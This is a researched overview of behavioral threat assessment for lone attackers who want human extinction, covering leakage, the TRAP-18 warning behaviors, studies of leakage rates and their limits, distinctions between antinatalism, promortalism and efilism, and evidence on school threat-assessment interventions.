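# Threat assessment and warning signs in lone attackers who want human extinction

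## Leakage, threat assessment and pro-extinction views: the basic ideas

Threat assessment, short for behavioral threat assessment, is the work of identifying, investigating and managing a person who may be moving towards violence against a particular target. Police forces, schools, employers and mental health services practice it. They judge the person by what he has said, written, bought and visited, and by how any of this has changed recently. Many attackers tell someone what they intend, or publish it, before they act. Practitioners call this leakage, and much of their evidence comes from it.

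Leakage matters especially for lone actors, people who plan and carry out an attack without direction from a group. Police can intercept a group's internal messages and monitor its meetings, but a lone actor may leave little evidence besides what he reveals to others. A few lone actors have wanted humanity, or all sentient life, to end, and some of them drew on philosophical views that far more people hold peacefully. An assessor who meets someone with such views has to judge the danger separately from the belief, which requires some knowledge of the philosophy as well as of threat assessment methods.

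### Leakage and the direct threat

Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, define leakage as the communication to a third party of an intent to harm a target. The third party is usually a relative, friend or colleague, but can also be a stranger who reads a blog or watches a video. A directly communicated threat, by contrast, goes to the target or to the police. For example, if a dismissed bus driver tells his brother, "I'm going to shoot the depot manager," that is leakage, but if he phones the manager and says, "I'm going to shoot you," he has made a directly communicated threat.

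In her 2000 study of school shooters for the FBI, O'Toole had defined leakage much more loosely, as any clue to feelings, fantasies or attitudes that might signal a coming act of violence, including doodles and tattoos. A violent poem counts as leakage under that definition, but under the newer one only if it conveys an intent to harm a target. Researchers have used both definitions, so their figures are hard to compare.

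Some cases are hard to classify even under the narrow definition. In 2009 Maurice Clemmons told people to watch television the next day because he was going to shoot some police officers, and the next morning he killed four of them in a coffee shop in the Seattle area. That was clearly leakage. The case of Charles Whitman, who killed 14 people from the clock tower of the University of Texas in 1966, is less clear. Five months earlier, he had told a university psychiatrist that he fantasized about going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. Meloy and O'Toole treat this as leakage, though strictly Whitman had reported a fantasy and not an intent. The psychiatrist took no action, and later explained that other students made similar references to violence. He was probably right that such remarks were common, which makes it difficult to act on any single one.

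Some people leak because they want attention or enjoy feeling powerful, some want to frighten others, and some are too anxious or excited to keep quiet. Meloy and O'Toole reject the popular idea that leakage is generally a plea to be stopped, since that would imply a conscience they rarely see in these cases. Research on attacks against public figures gives the idea slightly more support. A few of the attackers who sent anonymous threats seem to have been ambivalent and to have hoped that someone would intervene, but an assessor can hardly count on a person who leaks wanting to be stopped.

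A warning sign is most likely to be lost when it depends on a bystander, meaning anyone placed to notice it, to act. Bystanders are often untrained and have strong reasons to explain the sign away, telling themselves that he was joking, that they were busy, or that he never really said it. The more people who know, the less likely any one of them is to act. Weeks before Sirhan Sirhan shot Robert Kennedy in 1968, he told a garbage collector that he would shoot him, but the man took no action.

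### From the Secret Service to the assessment team

Modern threat assessment grew out of the protection of American presidents. In 1992 the US Secret Service, which guards them, began the Exceptional Case Study Project with the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Justice Department. Its researchers spent five years studying all 83 people known to have attacked, or come within reach of attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Sixty-seven had acted alone. The researchers also interviewed attackers in prison about how they had chosen their targets and prepared. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the researchers told the prisoners that, as attackers, they were among the few experts on the subject, and most said they would be glad to talk.

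Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, led the project. They published the results in *Assassination in the United States* (1999). They also wrote a handbook for police, which came out in 1998 and again in 2000 as *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*. Fein and Vossekuil found no profile of an assassin. The attackers ranged in age from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had ever been arrested for violence. Serious mental illness seldom explained the attack, and it usually did not stop those who had it from planning. Most motives were personal, such as fame, revenge or an end to private pain, but the study's list of eight also includes saving the world or fixing a world problem. That motive is uncommon in the study, but it is the closest to that of attackers who want extinction.

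Fein and Vossekuil's best-known finding is that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand, so the absence of a threat is no reason to assume that someone is safe. They therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one. A man serving several life sentences in a maximum-security prison who writes to the governor that he will kill him has made a threat. But he has little chance of getting near the governor, and he may want a transfer to another prison or status among the inmates. Someone who attends three of a politician's speeches within a few weeks, brings a pistol to the last one, and cannot plausibly explain why poses a threat even if he has never said anything hostile. Fein and Vossekuil want police to investigate both kinds of case, since a threat may be a real warning and is usually an offense in its own right.

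The project studied people who attacked or nearly did, with no comparison group of people who behaved in similar ways and then did nothing. Its findings can therefore describe how attackers behave, but they cannot show how likely someone who behaves that way is to attack.

Threat assessment turned away from profiles because they predict targeted violence poorly. Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999), in *Threat Assessment*, point out that such violence is so rare that nearly everyone who fits a profile will never commit it, while some people who do commit it will not fit. An agent who relied on the classic picture of a male presidential assassin would have overlooked Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, two women who each tried to kill a president. Statistical formulas also predict poorly, because the base rate, the share of a population that will commit such an attack, is tiny. Borum and colleagues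 recommend that investigators ask whether a subject's recent behavior suggests that he is moving towards an attack on a particular target, rather than whether he fits a profile.

The FBI carried this thinking into schools. Its researchers reviewed 18 school shootings and foiled attempts. In July 1999, three months after the Columbine High School massacre in Colorado, the bureau held a symposium in Virginia for 160 teachers, police officers, prosecutors and clinicians, including someone from each of the 18 schools who had known the shooter or would-be shooter. In the resulting report, *The School Shooter*, O'Toole warned schools against using checklists of danger signs, because many adolescents who will never hurt anyone show some of the traits listed. She also warned against responding to every threat in the same way. Most people who make threats will not carry them out, she wrote, and a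 school should ask how credible and serious the threat is and whether the student has the resources, intent and motivation to act on it.

Since then, the work has passed largely to teams of police officers, psychologists, school or personnel managers and social workers, who pool what they know. They do this because people close to the subject see different things. His mother may see the gun while a classmate hears the remark, and neither knows what the other knows. The FBI's *Threat Management for the Lone Offender*, guidance for its own agents and local police, likewise advises investigators that they may have only part of the information.

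### How a case runs

The dismissed driver's case begins when his brother contacts someone, but in many cases nobody makes that contact. According to Fein and Vossekuil, someone in the brother's position must first recognize that the remark is worrying, believe that somebody in authority should hear about it, understand that the authorities want to hear about it, and know whom to call. An agency can help with the last two by making itself known, so outreach to families, colleagues and the public is part of its job.

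When the report comes in, an assessor checks whether the driver is already known and whether the brother is credible. Borum and colleagues note that people sometimes file false reports, out of revenge or to draw attention away from their own plans. The assessor then decides whether to open an investigation. If the report shows only an odd or inappropriate interest in the target, Fein and Vossekuil advise presuming the person is harmless and looking for facts that would show otherwise. If he has been seeking or using weapons, the assessor instead presumes he is a real threat and looks for facts that would clear him.

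The assessor gathers facts about five things: the events that brought the person to attention, his background and present life, any behavior connected with an attack, his motive, and how he chose the target. In the driver's case, the assessor finds out whether he owns a gun and when he got it, whether he has been back to the depot, whether he has talked about other workplace shootings, what he has lost besides the job, and who else he blames. The assessor also asks the people around him whether they are afraid of him. Where possible, the assessor confirms the answers from a second source. For example, if the driver says he was out of town on the day somebody saw him outside the depot, the assessor looks for a hotel receipt.

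Someone usually interviews the driver at some point. Fein and Vossekuil prefer to do it at his home, where the interviewer may see writings, pictures and weapons. The FBI's behavioral analysts are more cautious, because they had seen cases in which a direct approach risked making a suspect angrier or more desperate. They advise against visiting him only to satisfy procedure. They also treat the interview as a chance to change his mind. Most people who plan an attack have mixed feelings about it, so the interviewer mostly listens, lectures little, and asks what he has already lost by pursuing the plan and what might improve if he dropped it.

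The team must next judge how far the driver has moved toward violence. Practitioners describe a path from a grievance and the idea of violence, through talk, planning and preparation, to an approach to the target. The FBI warns that people move along it unevenly. They speed up, stall, or leave a plan alone for months, more because of events in their lives than because of their character. Its analysts consider whether the person thinks violence is justified, whether he has the means and the organization to carry it out, what steps he has already taken or laws he has broken, how committed he is, how worried other people are, and whether he would cooperate with efforts to lower the risk. The words the driver's brother heard at dinner are consistent with very different answers. The driver might bitterly resent the manager but have no gun and no further plan, or he might have bought a pistol the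 week after his dismissal and twice sat in his car outside the depot.

What the team does follows from that judgment:

- With a low risk, it may simply stay in contact with him and his family, help him with debts or a job search, and let him know that people are paying attention.
- If he is despairing or ill, it looks for treatment, and in some places a court can order it. Legal standards differ, and Meloy and O'Toole note that some jurisdictions require an overt act of violence before anyone can commit a person to a hospital.
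- If he has guns, relatives may persuade him to hand them over, or police may take them where the law allows.
- With a serious risk, the team monitors him closely and police arrest him if he has broken the law.

In every case the team tells the target, or whoever protects the target, and may change the target's routine or security. Therapists can have a separate duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens. The California Supreme Court imposed this duty in its 1976 Tarasoff ruling, and most American states later adopted a version of it.

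The team keeps checking whether its plan is working and changes it if it isn't. It watches for dates that could unsettle the man, such as, in the driver's case, the hearing of his appeal against dismissal. It also looks for things that steady him, such as a good therapist or a new job. When he no longer seems to pose a threat, the team closes the case. Fein and Vossekuil advise keeping the file for at least several years, because some people come to investigators' attention again long after the first investigation ends.

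### The eight warning behaviors

Assessors needed a common vocabulary for the changes in conduct that should worry them. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012), in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment*, supplied the list that most of them now use. A warning behavior, in their sense, is an act that gives evidence of rising or accelerating risk. There are eight, here in plain words after the fuller definitions in Deisinger's *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (2021):

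- Pathway: researching, planning, preparing or starting an attack.
- Fixation: a growing and unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause, usually while work or social life falls apart.
- Identification: taking on the role of a warrior, modeling oneself on earlier attackers, or seeing oneself as the agent of a cause.
- Novel aggression: a first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, which may serve as a test of whether one can do it.
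- Energy burst: more frequent or more varied activity connected with the target, even if each act looks innocent.
- Leakage: telling a third party of an intent to harm a target.
- Last resort: growing desperation, in words or deeds, and a conviction that only violence is left.
- Directly communicated threat: threatening the target or the police before the attack.

The dismissed driver has certainly shown one of the eight warning behaviors, leakage. Meloy and O'Toole hold that an assessor who considers a single leak without looking for more leakage or for the other seven behaviors will probably misjudge the case.

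The same eight make up the first part of TRAP-18, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, a guide for trained assessors of people who may commit ideological violence. Collins and Goodwill (2020), in *Preventing single actor extremist attacks*, explain that the assessor marks each item present, absent or unknown, and that no formula converts the marks into a probability. Research on past cases is needed to judge how well the items distinguish attackers from other people. The second part consists of ten longer-term characteristics. Four concern the person's life. These are a thwarted career, a failure to form lasting sexual relationships, mental disorder and a history of criminal violence. Five concern the person's cause. These are a personal grievance fused with moral outrage, a belief system that justifies the act, rejecting an extremist group or being rejected by one, dependence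 on an online community, and thinking that has become rigid, contemptuous and violent. The tenth is inventiveness in planning.

Under this scheme, a belief that life should end could at most count towards a longer-term characteristic, not a warning behavior, and only if the person uses it to justify an intent to act. Someone who writes online that humanity ought to die out is expressing an opinion, which would become leakage if they added that they were going to kill people at a named building next week.

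### Antinatalism, promortalism and efilism

Three philosophical positions recur among attackers who wanted human extinction, and news reports often confuse them. Assessors need to tell them apart because they make different claims about people who are already alive.

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Its best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no matching disadvantage, so creating someone harms them, however pleasant their life. A reader might ask why, if absent pain is good when nobody is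 there to enjoy it, absent pleasure is not bad when nobody is there to miss it.

If everyone accepted Benatar's argument and stopped having children, humanity would die out within a few generations, so in that sense it is a pro-extinction view. But it does not permit killing. The whole argument depends on the claim that "Those who never exist cannot be deprived," as a summary by his publisher puts it, reprinted in The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). Killing people who already exist does deprive them of whatever good their lives still held. Benatar rejects violence, and Baumgartner (2025) reports in *Killing for Nothing* that he has vehemently denied any association with the more fascist parts of the antinatalist movement.

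Promortalism adds the claim that it is better for beings that already exist to die sooner. Somebody can believe this and still think it monstrous to kill. To justify killing, a promortalist must also believe that one may impose what is better on people who have not agreed to it. Baumgartner includes that premise in his definition, since he describes promortalists as favoring earlier death whether voluntary or not. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 called himself a promortalist, and a manifesto attributed to him contains a different argument. It holds that an early death spares the person future suffering and, more importantly, spares other sentient beings the suffering that person's existence would cause them. A killer who reasons this way need not claim that death benefits the victim.

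Efilism takes its name from "life" spelled backwards. It grew out of antinatalism among a small online following, mainly around a YouTuber known as inmendham, and it opposes all sentient life rather than only human births. Animals cannot be persuaded to stop breeding, so ending all suffering would require someone to act on creatures that never agreed to it. Marc-André Argentino, a Canadian extremism researcher whom Baumgartner cites, describes efilism as claiming a moral imperative to destroy sentient life. Stated that way, efilism is the only one of the three positions that by its own logic permits killing, and it might even require it. Efilists can avoid that conclusion by adding a rule against violence or by arguing that attacks cause more suffering than they prevent, and many evidently do. The Intercept reports that inmendham posted a video denouncing the Palm Springs bombing the day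 after it happened.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

American law enforcement has a newer label for attackers of this general kind, "nihilistic violent extremism", which means violence driven by hatred of humanity or society rather than by a political program. Officials have used it above all for 764, an online network whose members groom and exploit children. In one case, court documents describe the members as working to destroy civilized society by corrupting vulnerable people. The label also covers attackers who admire school shooters and want to become one of them. Agencies can use it to open and group cases that fit neither white supremacy nor jihadism, the categories counterterrorism police have mostly relied on.

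It is less informative about what any one of these people believes. A member of 764 may have no moral theory at all, while an efilist believes that suffering is the greatest evil and that ending it is a duty. For that reason, Argentino holds that efilism is not nihilistic. This disagreement began to matter in practice when investigators had to classify the Palm Springs bomber.

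## What studies of past attackers found

Too few attackers have wanted human extinction to study them statistically. Assessors' knowledge of lone actors comes mostly from studies of jihadists, white supremacists, anti-government militants, opponents of abortion, and mass shooters with private grudges. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) compared lone-actor terrorists with mass murderers in a set of 183 American offenders. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) reviewed research on attackers with different ideologies and concluded that no ideology has a profile of its own. If that is right, much of what follows should also apply to someone who wants all life to end, though that is an extrapolation.

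### How many attackers told someone

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism alone. According to a summary of its findings in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021), somebody else knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology in 79 percent of cases. Family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism in 64 percent, and somebody knew specifics of the preparations in 58 percent.

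The FBI's *Lone Offender Terrorism Report* (2019) reviewed 52 men who attacked in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to the homeland security news site HSToday, it included only men who had mostly radicalized in the country, had been both the main planner and the main attacker, and had acted for a social, political or ideological goal. In a quarter of the cases, at least one other person knew of the attacker's research, planning or preparation, which is less than half the comparable figure in Gill and colleagues' study.

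WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism*, a summary for the water industry, also lists two much higher figures. Ninety-six percent of the men had produced writing or video for other people to see, and in every case a bystander had voiced concern about the man's behavior before the attack. Neither figure measures leakage, because the first can include a political essay that doesn't mention violence, and the second can include a mother saying she is worried that her son has become hostile and withdrawn.

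Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, applied the narrow definition of leakage to a different population, 170 people responsible for American shootings between 1966 and 2019 that killed at least four people in a public place. Using public records, they found that 79 of them (46.5 percent) had told a third party that they intended to do harm. Only 35, about one in five of all the shooters, had threatened a shooting. The other 44 had spoken of violence more generally.

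The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2016), a British defense think tank, found nearly the same rate, 46 percent, among lone-actor terrorists in Europe. Its definition was looser than that of Peterson and colleagues because it also counted people who had revealed only their extreme views.

Rose and Morrison found one of the highest rates of leakage, in 26 of 31 people. They drew the 31 from court records on 191 people charged in the United States with activities connected to the Islamic State. All 31 had been convicted, and had planned, carried out or helped with an attack between 2014 and 2019 without direction from the group. Only 12 had acted entirely alone, and the others had one or two partners. Twenty-five had revealed an intent to attack, and 20 had given specifics. Rose and Morrison also cite two earlier studies with similar rates. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that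 86 percent of their lone actors had told others of their radical convictions, and Meloy and Gill (2016) found leakage in 85 percent of 111 lone-actor terrorists.

| Study | Sample | What other people knew or could see | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 52 lone attackers, United States, 1972–2015 | Research, planning or preparation | 25% |
| | | Writing or video made for others to see | 96% |
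| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass shooters, United States, 1966–2019 | Intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| | | Intent to carry out a shooting | 21% |
| RUSI | Lone-actor terrorists in Europe | Extreme views or intent | 46% |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone-actor terrorists, including some who only planned | Commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% |
| | | Intent (known to family or friends) | 64% |
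| | | Specifics of preparation | 58% |
| Rose and Morrison | 31 people inspired by the Islamic State, United States, 2014–2019 | Any leakage, including support for the group | 84% |
| | | Intent to attack | 81% |
| | | Specifics of the plan | 65% |
| Meloy and Gill | 111 lone-actor terrorists, United States and Europe | Leakage, as an item of TRAP-18 | 85% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | Lone-actor terrorists | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |

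### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Relatives may know that a man hates the government, that he means to hurt somebody, or that he has bought a rifle and chosen a date, and fewer people learn of the specific plans than of the hatred. In Gill and colleagues' sample, other people knew about the attacker's ideology in 79 percent of cases and about his preparations in 58 percent. Peterson and colleagues' figure falls by more than half when they count only threats of a shooting.

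Some studies also define leakage more broadly than others. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review of men and women who killed their partners, uses "leakage" for the narrow sense and "leaking" for the broad one. The same group of attackers could have a rate of 80 percent under the broad definition and 25 percent under the narrow one.

Definitions explain only part of the difference. Gill and colleagues and the FBI both looked at whether anyone else knew of the preparations. Gill and colleagues found that someone did in 58 percent of cases, while the FBI found 25 percent. The figures probably differ because the FBI studied only men who went through with an attack, while Gill and colleagues included people who had only planned one. Police often uncover a plot because somebody talked, so a sample with many foiled plots will include many cases in which someone else knew.

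Only five of the 31 offenders in Rose and Morrison's sample had begun an attack. Two of them were among the 26 offenders who had leaked their intent, and three were among the five who had not. Undercover FBI agents or informants had been in contact with 22 of the 26 leakers and none of the other five. Rose and Morrison take this as evidence that leakage helps police to intervene, which is plausible. But they included only convicted offenders, so their sample excludes anyone who told no one and died in his attack. Some of the leakage was also a response to the investigation. In one case, an offender mentioned a temple he wanted to shoot up, and the informant asked him when he was thinking of doing it.

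Contacts with the FBI account for only part of the leakage rate, since 18 of the 22 people involved had also leaked to someone else. Rose and Morrison calculate that 71 percent would still count as leakers if those contacts were excluded. But undercover work may explain part of the difference between American and European figures. Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph (2020), in *Application of the TRAP-18 Framework*, point out that American police rely heavily on sting operations, which they say European law does not permit.

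The FBI and Peterson samples have the opposite bias. They contain only attacks that nobody prevented, so they leave out would-be attackers who were arrested after telling someone, and they probably understate how often would-be attackers reveal their intentions. They are still the better guide to what people could have noticed before attacks that succeeded. About half of the mass shooters had told someone they intended to do harm, but across the two studies, someone heard something close to a plan in only a fifth to a quarter of cases.

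News coverage also affects the reported rates of leakage. Peterson and colleagues list earlier studies of mass killers, and the rates tend to be higher in the smaller samples of notorious cases. Among the 15 deadliest shootings of 1998 to 2018, 87 percent of the perpetrators had leaked violent thoughts or intent. The rate was 58 percent among 115 public mass shooters, and less than half among the 170 in Peterson and colleagues' own study. Reporters investigate the worst massacres most thoroughly and find more people who remember such a remark. This might also explain why the shooters known to have leaked killed more people on average (8.5) than the others (6.1).

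### Who hears it, and why attackers talk

In Peterson and colleagues' study, 52 of the 79 leakers had told someone in person, while ten had done it online. Fifteen told a coworker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, eight a friend or neighbor, seven a classmate, and five a bartender or waitress. Only three told a mental health professional and two the police. Young shooters were the most likely to leak. Eighteen of the 21 who were 20 or younger had leaked, as had 12 of the 13 who attacked a primary or secondary school.

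The audience for leakage also depends on the attacker's milieu. RUSI found that 45 percent of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers in Europe went to friends or family, compared with 18 percent for right-wing attackers. In Rose and Morrison's sample, people expressed support for the Islamic State mainly in writing, online and in public. They disclosed intent and specifics more often in speech, mostly to people they believed were fellow sympathizers. None of them announced on Twitter that they intended to attack. A police analyst who reads only public posts will therefore find many statements of belief but few plans. If the same holds for people with pro-extinction views, the person best placed to hear of a plan is probably someone who shares those views and may be reluctant to call the police.

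Some leaks come too late for anyone to act. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) reexamined the case of Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. They found 13 of the 18 TRAP-18 items, including four warning behaviors that suggested a high or imminent risk. However, his only leakage came about a minute before the attack. Researchers who record only whether an attacker leaked would group Bowers with someone who told his wife well in advance.

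Peterson and colleagues also tested whether shooters leak their plans to seek fame or as a cry for help. They expected leakage to go with manifestos, costumes and the study of earlier massacres if the motive was fame, and with suicidal feelings and a history of mental health care if it was a cry for help. The results fitted a cry for help better. With other factors held constant, shooters who had received counseling had seven times the odds of leaking, although the margin of error runs from two times to almost 25. Those who had been suicidal before the shooting had nearly four times the odds. They found no association between leakage and the signs of fame seeking, and they recommend responding to a leak with crisis care, because punishment may make a suicidal person worse.

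This is hard to reconcile with Meloy and O'Toole's view that leakage is rarely a plea to be stopped, and the data are not good enough to show which is right. Peterson and colleagues could count only the leaks and counseling that became public, and their analysis treated missing mental health information as a "no". Shooters whom reporters investigated thoroughly may therefore be more likely to be recorded as having both leaked and seen a counselor than shooters whose lives got little attention. Despair may also lead a man to talk about killing without any hope that someone will intervene. The practical advice still holds, because a suicidal person needs help whatever he meant by the remark.

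### The evidence for TRAP-18

Leakage is one of 18 items in TRAP-18, which researchers have tested more than most similar guides. Assessors do not add the items up to a score, but the guide includes a rule of thumb, which Guldimann and Meloy explain by analogy with storm forecasts. If an assessor finds several of the longer-term characteristics but no warning behavior, he issues a "watch" and reviews the case regularly. A single warning behavior calls for a "warning", which means interviews, a records search and active management.

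Guldimann and Meloy make an exception for people who show three of the longer-term characteristics together: a grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that justifies acting, and thinking that has become absolute and contemptuous. They think this combination probably justifies active management even before any warning behavior appears, because in attackers the three tended to appear together with the warning behaviors. An efilist who has lost his job, blames other people for it and regards all parents as criminals is close to meeting all three. But the ideology item also requires an intent to act, and an assessor who forgets this will treat someone who only argues angrily for extinction as an urgent case.

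J. Reid Meloy, the forensic psychologist who developed TRAP-18, and three colleagues also studied the order in which its items appeared in 125 lone-actor terrorists who had attacked in Europe or North America. Most of the longer-term characteristics came before the warning behaviors, as the design of the guide assumes. In Justice Trends' *Dr. Reid Meloy*, he says that fixation typically comes before identification. A man might spend a year writing about little except the suffering of animals, and later start to describe himself as the soldier who will end it. Guldimann and Meloy suggest that this change from what a person thinks about to who he believes he is may be a critical sign that he is getting ready to act. The study of 125 people included only attackers, so it cannot show how many fixated people never make the change.

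Research on TRAP-18 also found that direct threats were uncommon, though less rare than in Fein and Vossekuil's study. About one in five of the lone-actor terrorists had threatened the target. In one comparison, attackers were less likely to have made a direct threat than people of concern who did not attack.

Trained researchers usually agree on how to mark the items. In a study of 22 European terrorists, the average agreement between two expert raters was 0.90 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Evidence about ordinary practitioners is scarcer and mixed. When 33 trained practitioners rated two cases with another guide, the British ERG22+, their agreement was only 0.47 and 0.59.

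Assessors may also lack the facts they need. Brugh and colleagues, who had no part in developing TRAP-18, applied it to 77 jihadist lone actors using only public information. Only four of the 18 items were rated present more often than absent or unknown: pathway, identification, personal grievance and ideology. Leakage was not among them, although Meloy and Gill had found it in 85 percent of their sample, also from open sources. The European cases had more gaps than the American ones, so fewer of the European attackers were rated high priority, even though everyone in the sample had taken part in an attack or belonged to a terrorist group. Missing information may also help explain why RUSI found a low rate of leakage despite defining it loosely. Police with search warrants and interviews would know far more than these researchers did, but a teacher or an online forum moderator might know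 less.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison group

The main weakness of all this research is that it begins with an attack and looks backwards. Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, found 17 papers that applied the guide, six of them case studies, and all 17 were retrospective. In a broader review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published up to the end of 2021 and found 20 that tested a guide of this kind. None of the 20 assessed people first and then followed them to see what they did.

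Looking backwards distorts the evidence in two ways. The first is hindsight bias. Suppose the dismissed bus driver who told his brother that he would shoot the depot manager does so. Detectives and reporters question everyone who knew him. A colleague recalls that he had become obsessed with the manager, and a neighbor recalls that he had been coming and going at odd hours. If he instead finds another job and forgets the matter, nobody questions them, and the colleague, if asked, would say that he had been in a bad mood for a while. A researcher who knows that the driver killed someone may also mark an ambiguous warning sign as present when he would have marked it absent had there been no attack.

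The lack of a comparison group, which also limited the Secret Service's study, is a separate problem. If 85 percent of attackers leaked their intent, but 85 percent of all angry men who lose their jobs said such things too, an assessor couldn't use these remarks to tell the two groups apart. Assessors need to know how much more common a sign is among attackers than among other people who might come to their attention. Even a good sign will mostly flag harmless people, because attackers are so rare.

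A number of researchers have therefore compared attackers with people who did not attack:

- Böckler and colleagues compared radicalized people who committed extremist violence with others who did not, 80 in all. If one picked an attacker and a non-attacker at random, the attacker would have more TRAP-18 items present about 88 percent of the time.
- Challacombe and Lucas compared 30 violent and 28 nonviolent members of the sovereign citizen movement, Americans who deny that the government has authority over them. The number of items present sorted 76 percent of them correctly. Leakage was among the items that were more common in the violent group.
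- Meloy and colleagues compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people whom police or mental health services had treated as a security concern and who had not attacked. The attackers more often showed pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Leakage did not separate the two groups.

Rose and Morrison describe another study in which leakage also failed to distinguish school shooters from other worrying students, although five other warning behaviors were significantly more common among the shooters. Leakage can still be useful, because people often come to an assessor's attention by saying something alarming. But when people in both groups have done so, leakage can't be used to distinguish them. This fits Meloy and Gill's suggestion that leakage may be the point where a case begins. To judge whether the person is dangerous, an assessor would do better to look at whether he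 has started preparing, has begun to see himself as a fighter, or is running out of time or alternatives.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues combined four of the comparisons, covering 238 people, and found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of TRAP-18 items present and extremist violence. They regard this as suspiciously good. Well-established guides to sexual and violent reoffending, which researchers have tested far more often, reach roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The four results also differed widely. In one study, only two of the 44 participants had been violent, and both scored higher than everyone else, so its nearly perfect result depends on two people. In another, the correlation was 0.21.

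Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues also note that the developer of TRAP-18 is an author of most of the studies and may receive royalties from its sale. They do not accuse anyone of misconduct, but in related fields developers tend to report better results for their own instruments than independent researchers do. Another concern is that the studies tested the number of items present, whereas an assessor is supposed to weigh the items and reach a judgment. None of the 20 studies tested whether those final judgments were right. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues acknowledge that a forward-looking study would be very difficult because attackers are so rare and police records are so hard to obtain. They conclude that the guides are useful lists of things to consider but should never be the only basis for an important security decision.

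For *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow and colleagues surveyed 2,108 members of the public about known risk factors and compared their answers with data on lone-actor terrorists. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed and to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder. They were less likely to have children or to have been to university. Studies of attackers alone could not have shown these differences. But most of these factors are fixed features of a person's life that millions of people share, and they are closer to the old profiles than to the changes in behaviour that assessors look for. The two sets of data are also not strictly comparable, because the members of the public answered for themselves, while researchers pieced together the terrorists' lives from other records.

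Guldimann and Meloy answer the critics differently, arguing that assessors try to prevent attacks and do not need to predict who will attack. They compare this to public health, where doctors treat high blood pressure in many patients without knowing which of them would have had a stroke. The argument works well for help with debts, depression or a job search, which does little damage to a harmless person. It is weaker for surveillance, a hospital order or an arrest, where it matters a great deal whether the person would ever have hurt anyone.

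Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues report that a British guide, Identifying Vulnerable People, worked worse for animal rights activists and school shooters than for Islamists, Irish republicans and right-wing extremists. Both groups scored markedly lower on it, and its items had poor internal consistency for either group. This is a problem for applying such guides to extinctionist attackers, because some efilists share the activists' concern with animal suffering and several of the attackers who wanted humanity gone were school shooters. Nobody has reported the same weakness in TRAP-18, but the claim that such guides work for any ideology rests mainly on tests with the more familiar ideologies.

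### Whether intervention works

Warning signs are of limited use unless people can act on them, and the best evidence on whether they can comes from schools. Dewey Cornell, a forensic clinical psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed guidelines for school staff to evaluate how serious a student's threat is instead of automatically expelling the student. He then tested the guidelines in a trial that randomly assigned which schools used them. According to the University of Virginia, Cornell knew of no earlier randomized trial of threat assessment of any kind.

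The trial measured how schools responded to students who had made threats. In schools that used the guidelines, these students were more likely to receive counseling and a parent meeting, and less likely to get a long suspension or a transfer to another school. Cornell and Lovegrove's *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* reports an odds ratio of 0.35 for long suspensions, so the odds were nearly three times as high in the comparison schools. This benefits the students, most of whom would never have hurt anybody. The trial did not measure whether the guidelines prevent school shootings, which are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of schools to detect an effect.

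Other studies cover more schools but support weaker conclusions. Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, compared 95 Virginia high schools that used the guidelines with 131 that used another form of threat assessment and 54 that had none. They asked ninth graders whether other students had victimized them and whether they would seek help about bullying or a threat. Schools with the guidelines averaged 10 long suspensions and the others averaged 15, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*. The researchers adjusted for school size, poverty and local crime, but the schools had chosen their own approach, and those that adopted the guidelines may already have been calmer or better run.

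A statewide study in Virginia looked at what happened after schools assessed students' threats. The National Institute of Justice reports that over four school years ending in 2017–18, no threat led to a serious injury, and in about 97 percent of cases the student made no attempt to carry out the threat. Eighty-four percent of the students could stay at their school. These results don't establish that assessment prevented violence, because most threats are empty and a school that did nothing might also have seen very few attempts. The study is still useful to a principal who thinks expulsion is the only safe choice, because it shows that a school can keep most of these students without a serious injury.

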